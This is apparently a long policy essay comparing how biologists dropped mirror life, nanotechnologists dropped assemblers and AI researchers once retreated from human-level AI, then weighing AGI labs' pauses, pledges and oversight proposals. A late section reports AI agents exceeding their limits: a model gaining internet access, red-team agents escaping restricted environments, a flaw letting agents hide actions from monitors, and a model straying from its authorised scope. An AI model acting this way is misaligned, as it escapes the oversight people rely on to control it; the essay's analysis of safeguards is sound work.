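A mirror bacterium's one handicap would be that it could digest fewer of the nutrients around it. But some bacteria live on simple molecules that have no handedness, and a mirror version of one of those could live on the same molecules. The makers of a mirror bacterium could also design it to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but the two scientists think that someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove this safeguard.

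### How biologists turned against their own goal

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects to the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a favourite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, recalls that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. The biologists hoped to learn how life began and to use mirror microbes to make long-lasting drugs.

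The foundation awarded a grant that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the recipients. Chinese and German agencies also funded work on mirror biology.

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that ordinary organisms would have no defence against mirror life. For nearly three decades hardly anyone followed this up, because mirror life seemed remote. No immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Glass says the chemists and the synthetic biologists also didn't know how much progress the other group had made.

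People outside the field acted first. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began to fund biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Esvelt looked into mirror life. Over dinner in February 2022, he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted found one. Relman told Ornes that something about the argument "was new to every person".

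The inquiry then involved the people who wanted to build mirror cells. Adamala joined a group that was looking for a good argument that mirror life would not wipe out humanity. Through late 2023 and early 2024, the group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Adamala became convinced that the danger was real and was embarrassed that she had not thought of it herself. Common Dreams, citing the Guardian, dates her change of course to 2023. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and a colleague took him through the arguments on both sides. He concluded that much of his work over 20 years could have been leading to a catastrophe.

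These scientists had good reason to resist the conclusion because it counted against their own projects. Their change of mind is therefore fairly strong evidence that the argument is serious. However, they weren't a random sample of biologists, and the inquiry started with a foundation that was looking for catastrophic risks.

### What changed in words, money and work

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had previously wanted to create mirror bacteria. The group asked governments not to permit research with that goal, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because a molecule cannot reproduce or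 evolve.

The request therefore ruled out a goal but still allowed most of the methods. This distinction is easy to miss. Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times that the group wanted a ban on research that "could lead to" such an organism, which would be a much broader restriction.

After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Organisers held further meetings that year in Paris, Manchester and Washington.

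The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropies then announced that they would not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* barred federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote extends this to the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded research, or purely computational work unless it involves certain foreign institutions, people or countries.

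Two scientists wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found no group known to be working towards that goal in July 2026.

Mirror life offers at least three of the four kinds of evidence for a changed goal: new words, new funding rules and abandoned projects. The abandoned projects are the most impressive evidence but also the easiest to overrate. Nobody can yet make all the parts of a mirror bacterium, or even assemble an ordinary one from non-living parts, so the researchers gave up a goal they were still far from reaching. The report of a complete halt also comes from the people who asked for it, and their count would not include a secret project.

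It is too early to know whether the change will last. In 2024 the 38 scientists expected mirror bacteria to be possible in 10 to 30 years. Earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times, researchers at Adamala's university reported assembling a synthetic cell called SpudCell from non-living chemicals. It copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. SpudCell isn't a mirror cell and, according to the article, isn't alive, but anyone who learns to build ordinary cells will know part of how to build mirror ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. There is no binding worldwide ban, so biologists will have to keep rejecting this goal as it gets easier to reach.

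### The dissent

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, is the best-known critic of the new limits. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms lie "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group needed nearly four years to synthesise a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, which would all have to fold correctly and assemble in the right places at the right times.

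Zhu agrees that nobody should create molecules or organisms that could endanger people or the environment, but he opposes early restrictions on basic research. He proposes waiting until someone assembles the first ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he thinks governments would still have time to act. But SpudCell suggests that the first ordinary cell might not be very far away, and governments can take years to agree on a treaty.

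Most of the practical disagreement is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. He expects it to speed up drug discovery by producing mirror-image peptides (short chains of amino acids) in large numbers. Adamala would have research stop just before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, because she thinks it would be fairly straightforward to get from there to a self-replicating organism. Zhu thinks there is still a wide gap between the two.

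A workshop in Washington in September 2025 did not settle the question. The published proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), lists individual speakers' points and states that they do not represent a consensus. One speaker suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another thought it was premature to identify measures for reducing the risk, and a third said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. The proceedings report these disagreements openly, although the campaigners' own non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, had asked for the workshop.

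The speaker who suggested the red line, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas, nevertheless told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race. Other sceptics point out that some pathogens already carry both left- and right-handed sugars, and that immune systems can recognise both.

The *Science* paper's 38 authors may also have been more worried than other professionals. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of 125 people at a meeting, including biosafety officers, life scientists and congressional staff. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% answered "don't know", 27% "moderately risky", 18% "very risky" and 16% "extremely risky". Only about a third chose one of the top two answers. Biologists dropped the goal without first agreeing on how dangerous it was.

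### How nanotechnology lost its assemblers

Nanotechnologists dropped the goal that had made their field famous but kept its name. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting molecules together piece by piece. He expected them to transform medicine and manufacturing. He also warned that assemblers copying themselves out of control might consume the living world, a danger that became known as the "grey goo" problem.

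In 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and US federal spending on the field rose from roughly $270 million that year to roughly $460 million the next. The programme defined nanotechnology as work on structures of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Much of the work that fit this broad definition had nothing to do with assemblers.

In the spring of 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that researchers should give up self-replicating technologies because of the danger. The leaders of the new programme had reason to dislike this publicity. They mostly responded by arguing that nobody could build assemblers, rather than by agreeing that assemblers were dangerous and promising not to build them.

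Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" in a very small space. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up. Eric Drexler, who had proposed assemblers, replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that ribosomes already build complicated molecules under precise control. In their final exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that biological machinery works in water and can't make materials like steel, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

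Two days after the date of that issue, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version would have required a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for what assemblers would do. The final law instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process in which molecules arrange themselves, which chemists already studied. In its 2006 report, the National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well Drexler's kind of system would work, and recommended some experiments.

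Nanotechnology's shift from Drexler's assemblers to a broader definition has lasted for more than two decades. The US government has spent over $40 billion on nanotechnology, little of it on anything Drexler would call an assembler. Researchers produced useful work under the broader definition, such as the fatty nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in some Covid-19 vaccines. Drexler himself gave up part of his original idea, arguing in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix that molecular factories would not need self-replicating machines.

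But few people changed their minds about assemblers. Most of the scientists who joined the field in the 2000s had never wanted to build them, and the newcomers outnumbered the original enthusiasts without having to persuade them. The field's leaders also never accepted that assemblers were too dangerous to build, so they would have little reason not to build them if someone found a practical way.

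### AI's retreat from human-level machines

AI researchers have retreated once from the goal of human-level machines, mostly because funders lost patience. The first large cut was to machine translation, which American agencies had supported through the 1950s in the hope of reading Russian documents cheaply. In 1966 ALPAC, a seven-member committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reported that machines translated more slowly and less accurately than people and cost more, and that the government already had enough translators. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee recommended funding basic linguistics and tools to help human translators, but agencies stopped most of their support, and American research on machine translation nearly disappeared for over a decade.

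In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the whole of AI. His 1973 report divided the field into three parts. Lighthill approved of automation for particular industrial purposes and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. He was scathing about the third part, the attempt to build general-purpose robots, which was supposed to link the other two. Its programs worked in simplified settings but failed in realistic ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. If a robot has ten options at every step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans.

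In Britain, support for AI shrank to a few universities. In the United States, a 1969 law had already pushed the Pentagon's research agency towards projects with direct military uses, and in 1974 the agency cancelled a large speech-recognition programme. These periods of low funding are now called "AI winters". The two reports probably did not cause the first winter on their own, since researchers had promised a great deal and the officials funding them could see that the results fell short.

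Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which had more modest aims than the field had in 1956. Britain's new programme was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which left out the term AI. When the market for expert systems collapsed late in the decade, researchers had another reason to avoid the term, and they described their work as machine learning, informatics or pattern recognition. John Markoff of The New York Times wrote in 2005 that at the field's low point some had feared "being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers".

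AI researchers changed their goals as well as their vocabulary. From the mid-1980s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made its speech researchers compete on shared tests, so success came to mean fewer errors on a given set of recordings. Researchers produced better speech recognition, fraud detection and planning software. Nils Nilsson, a former president of AAAI, complained in "Eye on the Prize" (1995) that the field was losing sight of its original aim of building programs with general, human-like abilities. A few people kept pursuing that aim, and in the 2000s some of them adopted the name artificial general intelligence (AGI) for their work.

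This change passed all four tests of a changed goal and lasted for about a generation. It ended when deep learning began to work. The companies that had avoided the word "AI" started using it in their advertising again, and the largest investments went to laboratories that openly aimed to build human-level machines. The reversal came partly through machine translation, the field that a committee had once nearly ended. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and first tested it on translation.

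AI researchers in the 1980s had mostly stopped pursuing human-level AI because they thought it was out of reach. That reason disappeared once the goal looked reachable again. Biologists gave up mirror life because they thought it could be dangerous. That reason should get stronger as the technology improves, so their decision is more likely to last.

### Philip Agre's failed reform

Philip Agre tried to change AI from within as a doctoral student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s. He describes the attempt in "Toward a Critical Technical Practice: Lessons Learned in Trying to Reform AI" (1997). He wanted to change the field's picture of intelligence more than its ambition. Most researchers assumed that an intelligent agent builds an internal model of the world, works out a plan and then carries it out. Agre thought that people mostly get through ordinary life by improvising in familiar surroundings.

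To explain what was wrong, he had to learn to think outside his training. He writes that he had absorbed the field's taste for formal definitions so thoroughly that at first he could not read philosophy or anthropology beyond a popular level. He tried to translate each sentence into something he could program, and nothing was left. It took him years to see that AI's key words, such as "planning", had both an exact meaning inside a program and a loose, everyday one outside it, and that researchers switched between the two without noticing.

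AI researchers expected a critic to produce a working program, so Agre and his fellow student David Chapman wrote one. Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at hostile bees. It kept track of things by their current role, such as the bee chasing it, and responded to what was in front of it, without a map of the whole game or long plans.

Pengi was quite influential, but not in the way Agre wanted. Other researchers classified it as "reactive planning", a useful technique for robots that have to act quickly. They could use the technique without considering his criticism of the field's assumptions. Agre did not lead funders to change their priorities, and no laboratory is known to have dropped a project because of him. He left AI for the social study of technology, and his essay later had more readers among designers of interactive systems than among builders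 of intelligent ones.

Agre had no money to offer or danger to warn of. He asked colleagues to read difficult books from other disciplines when their own methods seemed to be working. Today's critics of AGI who want to spread goals across many disciplines face a similar problem. Any specific proposal that works can become another component of a general-purpose model.

### Comparing the conditions

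| Case | Distance from success | Commercial value of the goal | Who had to change | Agreement on the danger | Useful work that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life, 2022–2026 | At least a decade | Low | A few laboratories and their funders | Broad that nobody should build it, divided on the odds | Mirror-image drugs and research on ordinary synthetic cells |
| Molecular assemblers, 2000–2006 | Unknown, perhaps impossible | Enormous in theory, none soon | A few agencies and prominent chemists | Little, since the field's leaders denied that assemblers could work | Nanomaterials, electronics, drug delivery |
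| Human-level AI, 1966–1990s | Decades | Low | A handful of government funders | Hardly an issue | Speech recognition, fraud detection, planning |
| AI's picture of intelligence (Agre), 1980s | Not applicable | Rising, with expert systems | Hundreds of researchers | Not an issue | A technique for fast-acting robots |
| AGI today | Disputed, perhaps only years | Very high | Several frontier developers, their investors and at least two governments | Deeply divided | Probably most special-purpose AI |

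In the three cases where a goal really changed, a few funders could stop most of the work, and nobody was earning much from the goal itself. Useful work also survived each time, so the people who gave up the goal could usually keep their jobs and equipment. Agreement on the danger seems to matter less than one might expect, because it was a factor in only one case and was incomplete even there.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and it would be useful to compare them with communities that kept their goals despite similar conditions. Still, today's pursuit of AGI lacks the two features that the three successful cases share.

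### If biologists could give up mirror life, can AI researchers give up AGI?

People who want AI researchers to drop AGI can use mirror life as a precedent. Their argument would go like this:

1. Biologists gave up the creation of mirror life as a goal.
2. They did so because they thought it was too dangerous.
3. AI researchers are in a similar enough position with AGI.
4. So AI researchers can give up AGI.

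The first premise is true so far, though biologists lost little by giving up the goal of creating mirror life. Few people had held the goal, they had held it for only a few years, and most could continue closely related research.

The second premise is also probably true. These biologists were enthusiastic in 2019, and the technology improved over the next five years, so they can't have dropped the goal because it looked hopeless. The main change was in their beliefs about the danger.

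But the danger may have persuaded biologists to give up on mirror cells only because they had so little to gain from making them. They had once hoped to use the cells to mass-produce mirror molecules, but better chemical methods have made that unnecessary, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Jack Szostak, one of the two Nobel laureates among the 38 scientists, said that the other motivation was "just that it's a challenge".

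The dispute about mirror ribosomes suggests that researchers find it harder to agree about a dangerous line of research when it is also valuable. Many of the same people are weighing much the same catastrophe in both cases. They largely agree about mirror bacteria, which hardly anyone needs, but disagree about mirror ribosomes, which might help to make drugs. The ribosome's value may not be the only reason they disagree, since it is also a step further from the danger. Even so, AGI looks more like the ribosome in being valuable, and its backers expect it to be worth far more.

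Most of the argument depends on the third premise, and there are several good reasons to accept it. Some of the scientists who changed course had built careers on the work, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had in AI. Biologists acted while more than a third of one professional audience still answered "don't know", so AI researchers wouldn't need to settle every question about risk before acting. Biologists also found a way to separate the organism from the molecules, much as Anthony Aguirre wants to separate autonomous general systems from tools. In both fields, a developer's safeguards offer limited protection because other people may learn to remove them.

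The reasons to reject the third premise are stronger. A company that builds AGI first expects to gain a great deal from it, while a laboratory or country that released a mirror bacterium would be in as much danger as everyone else. Nearly everyone who understands the risk of mirror bacteria therefore has a selfish reason not to build one. Biologists only had to persuade each other that the danger was real, because they weren't in a race, whereas frontier developers could agree completely about the danger of AGI and still race to build it.

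The warning about mirror life was also new to most of the experts who heard it. For years, AI researchers have known the argument that AI is dangerous, and many have considered it and remained unconvinced, so repeating the biologists' method might not help much. In "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the question for eight weeks. Neither group's views changed much, and at the end the typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%.

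Biologists can also define what they should not build more easily than AI developers can. A cell made of mirror-image molecules either can reproduce or can't, although people disagree about which earlier step to stop at. AI developers improve general-purpose models gradually and do not agree on what AGI is, so a company could sincerely promise never to build AGI and later disagree with others about whether it had kept that promise.

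The mirror life case shows that scientists can give up an exciting goal because of its dangers, but it gives little reason to expect frontier developers to give up AGI. It is somewhat more relevant to university researchers, who depend on public funders and have no product to protect. The analogy would have been much better in about 2005, when a few enthusiasts wanted AGI, hardly anyone was paying for it, and most experts thought it was decades away.

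Mirror biology could become an even better example if Zhu or someone else shows that mirror ribosomes would make valuable drugs much cheaper, and biologists still refuse to build them because of what that might lead to. The biologists would then have given up something people wanted to buy, which none of the communities in these four cases has had to do.

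## Keeping the goal as a symbol while managing its risks

Frontier developers seem unlikely to give up AGI the way biologists gave up mirror life, which makes a compromise more attractive. AI researchers would keep AGI as a symbolic goal that inspires them and forms part of their identity, but they would follow separate rules about what to build and when to stop. A laboratory could mention AGI in speeches and job advertisements, but nobody there could justify a training run just by saying that it would bring AGI closer. Managers would have to end a project that broke the rules, even if it was their best route to AGI.

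Nobody seems to have argued for keeping the goal as a symbol while managing its risks, but OpenAI has come fairly close. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also ask for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They still intend to build very capable systems, so the goal is more than a symbol for them.

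### Which part is the ceremony?

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of decoupling, the gap between an organisation's words and its conduct, in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the plans, job titles and procedures that outsiders expect because these bring legitimacy and money, whether or not they help with the work. When these formal structures conflict with the work, staff keep the two separate by leaving goals vague, rarely inspecting each other's work and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith. A school, for example, can have strict rules about who counts as a graduate but hardly check what students have learned.

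Under the compromise, AGI would be a ceremonial goal and the safety rules would govern the actual work. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts the reverse at least as easily, with ceremonial safety rules and work still directed at AGI. Outsiders now expect an AI company to have a safety policy, so a company has reason to publish one even if its engineers ignore it. Decoupling formal goals from daily work also survives best where there is little inspection, and safety rules are of little use without inspection.

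Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a subtler problem in 2012, which is that staff sometimes faithfully follow a rule that does little to serve its purpose. For example, a developer could run every test in its safety policy and still not know whether its model is safe.

### Fifty years of promising to disarm

Governments have affirmed the goal of nuclear disarmament for more than half a century without achieving it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits every member to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that members must bring these negotiations to a conclusion. In 2000 the five members with nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, but none has set a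 date for doing so.

The world's stock of warheads did fall, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended, and the largest treaties behind them set their own limits, deadlines and inspections. The Article VI pledge mattered more to diplomacy than to these cuts. It gave countries without nuclear weapons something to demand from the five nuclear-weapon states, and it helped persuade them to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. So a goal that is affirmed but not seriously pursued can still bring people into an arrangement and give them grounds for complaint.

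Under the same treaty, members without nuclear weapons also promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, although North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb. At first glance, this is encouraging for the compromise, because governments combined a largely symbolic goal with rules that mostly worked.

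But disarmament remained symbolic under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the five nuclear-armed countries it recognizes did not want to disarm, so holding back took no self-control. AI companies do want AGI. Their position is more like that of a country that wants a bomb but has promised not to build one, and the treaty relies on inspectors to check that such countries keep their promise.

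### The argument for the compromise

The argument for keeping AGI as a symbol goes roughly like this:

1. The symbol brings benefits, such as recruits and a shared purpose.
2. People can separate the symbol from decisions about what to build.
3. The rules will hold as AGI comes within reach.
4. So researchers should keep AGI as a symbol and use rules to manage the risks.

The benefits in the first premise may depend on people believing that the goal is real. An investor, or an engineer who turned down other jobs to build AGI, would feel cheated on learning that the goal was only a slogan. But people can find purpose in a goal they never expect to reach. Many doctors, for example, would like to end disease but are content to treat patients.

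Safety may attract some of the same recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Amodei, says that many of the people it hired joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He has an interest in saying so, and the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. If Amodei is right, though, a company needs the symbol less than the symbol's defenders suppose.

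The main difficulty with the second premise is that a symbol influences who joins, and the people who join choose the projects. Someone who came to build AGI may later sit on the committee that decides whether to stop. An organisation can reduce this problem by giving the decision to people who don't build AI and own no shares. The rules can also name particular abilities instead of AGI, much as biologists kept mirror molecules while ruling out mirror organisms.

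AI companies have so far done this only in part. OpenAI's non-profit foundation controls its for-profit company, but only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by critics of the company's restructuring. The report concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". The second of those directors, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. His critics call the timing a public-relations move, but his background in AI safety suits the role.

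Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. thezvi welcomes what they have done but thinks they have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. So it is plausible that companies could do what the second premise says, but much less plausible that they do it now.

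### Why rules might fail near the goal

The closer a company gets to AGI, the more it stands to gain by breaking a promise to stop. Suppose the conditions under which it promised to stop have arisen. Let p be the chance that carrying on would get it to AGI, V the value of AGI to the company, and C the cost of the fines, lost customers and angry staff that would result from breaking the promise. If the company cares only about money, it will keep its promise while pV is less than C. If V is $1 trillion and C is $10 billion, it will break the promise once p passes 1%.

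As AGI gets closer, the company might become more afraid of it as well as more tempted by it. Let h be the chance that AGI leads to a disaster and L the company's loss if it does. The expected gain from carrying on is then p(V − hL). If L is $5 trillion and h is 10%, the company will keep its promise until p reaches 2%. If h is 20%, the company has nothing to gain from carrying on and will keep its promise however close AGI is.

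These numbers are invented, but the third premise does depend heavily on what the people in charge believe about h. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's prediction of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. But in his November essay, Amodei says that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". He may well believe both, since the first is a forecast for the whole world and the second is about what careful developers could achieve. Someone who believes both will tend to conclude that a careful company should carry on.

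Altman has described the temptation himself. In a post quoted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), he writes that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. That might prevent one company from dominating the others, but it does not give any company a reason to stop pursuing AGI.

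### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In 2018, OpenAI promised to help a "value-aligned", safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that the last stage of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, still cited this promise as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

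Altman left the promise out of his statement of principles in April 2026. He wrote instead that there would be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other AGI projects to make sure they had solved serious problems "before proceeding further". This wording covers more situations because it doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, but no specific event triggers it. He also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain this omission.

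Desmarais reads the omission as the end of the promise, which goes a bit too far, since OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026. But the promise was never easy to enforce, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values, how likely the rival was to succeed and what counted as AGI.

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, because former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as a central aim. But the two companies compete hard. When the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models during a dispute over military access, OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War, Desmarais reports. OpenAI's promise applies only when a rival is close to AGI, so the deal did not break it. Still, it is hard to imagine OpenAI handing its staff and computers to Anthropic based on a forecast.

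OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). This is weak evidence about its conduct, because Altman's principles still call for safe systems. The loss of the stop-and-assist promise casts more doubt on the third premise, because OpenAI could have repeated the promise in 2026 without giving anything up.

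### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a weaker promise. Semafor reported that under the new promise, Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead.

This is probably the clearest evidence against the third premise. Anthropic rewrote its rule before it had to choose between following it and breaking it under pressure, and the new version calls for a pause only when pausing would set the company back relatively little. OpenAI had created a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

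Anthropic's defenders can say that the old pledge was never credible, and that a weaker promise is better if the company will keep it. A company that paused alone might also lose its lead to a less careful competitor. The new policy requires the company to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more to check. These are decent reasons to change the pledge, but they will apply more strongly as AGI gets closer, so anyone relying on the next version of the policy should expect to hear them again.

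In late November 2026, however, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training begins.

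Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could cut a company's lead in half. Anthropic accepted that risk within two weeks of a record stock-market flotation, even though new shareholders do not usually welcome delays. The flotation raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The delay shows that a developer can put safety ahead of speed before something goes wrong. But Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay, and nobody outside the company could have required it. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out or why he would then stop. Even if Amodei is sincere, his promise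 is a weak safeguard because it depends on him changing his mind about his life's work.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, both times after its AI agents had acted outside the limits set for them. In August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it used to prepare its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that this was the second pause in three months.

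The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in places, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the disclosure, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting the safeguards it was using, but they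 had not verified this.

The pauses are evidence for the third premise. No law forced OpenAI to stop, and it later said that the September pause had a "real competitive cost". It also seems to have used the time well. But OpenAI didn't act until something had gone wrong, which is good enough only for accidents that people can recover from. It also decided for itself when to restart, and an 11-day pause is short even in an industry where a lead may last only three months.

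GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case in one respect, because OpenAI had finished the model and planned to release it in October. It shelved the release in September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The company therefore gave up sales, at least temporarily, because of a safety problem.

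But OpenAI had already built the model, and rules that only govern releases would let a company reach AGI and use it internally without ever selling it. An ordinary software company might also withhold a product that did things its customers had not authorised, so OpenAI's decision to withhold the model doesn't show much about how it would treat a dangerously capable model that behaved well.

### Rules that would apply to everyone

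A company is more likely to follow a burdensome rule if its rivals have to follow it too. The closest thing to a common set of rules so far is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies agreed to a board committee, internal controls and outside audits.

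Shared auditing could help because a company loses less by admitting an auditor if its rivals do the same, and the auditor may notice problems that employees are reluctant to mention. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms also concern how companies supervise their work, and they don't seem to include a point at which a company must stop. In the earlier example, the accord raises C only as much as companies care about being embarrassed.

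In November, Amodei called for legislation that would go much further. The legislation, which is only a proposal so far, would require risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves and measures to control the overall pace. As Mathur explains, regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases. That would take the decision away from the people who most want to carry on.

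NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises OpenAI's two-part November proposal. The industry would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, because even a perfectly aligned system could end up beyond human control. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The company thinks perplexity, used alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds.

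Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n tokens in a passage, its perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and track it during training, so they could use it to detect early that a model is approaching a limit.

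Perplexity has some drawbacks as a legal threshold. Scores depend on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so companies would all have to use the same test. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks, which doesn't necessarily improve their predictions of ordinary text. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on the measure, which should at least let outsiders see how closely perplexity tracks what models can do.

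The company says that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in May 2023 that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, with an international body to inspect them, and that companies could begin voluntarily. Three and a half years later, neither the limit nor the body exists. Altman also says that the new limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but people who want to raise a limit usually feel confident before others do.

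### Barring superintelligence for now

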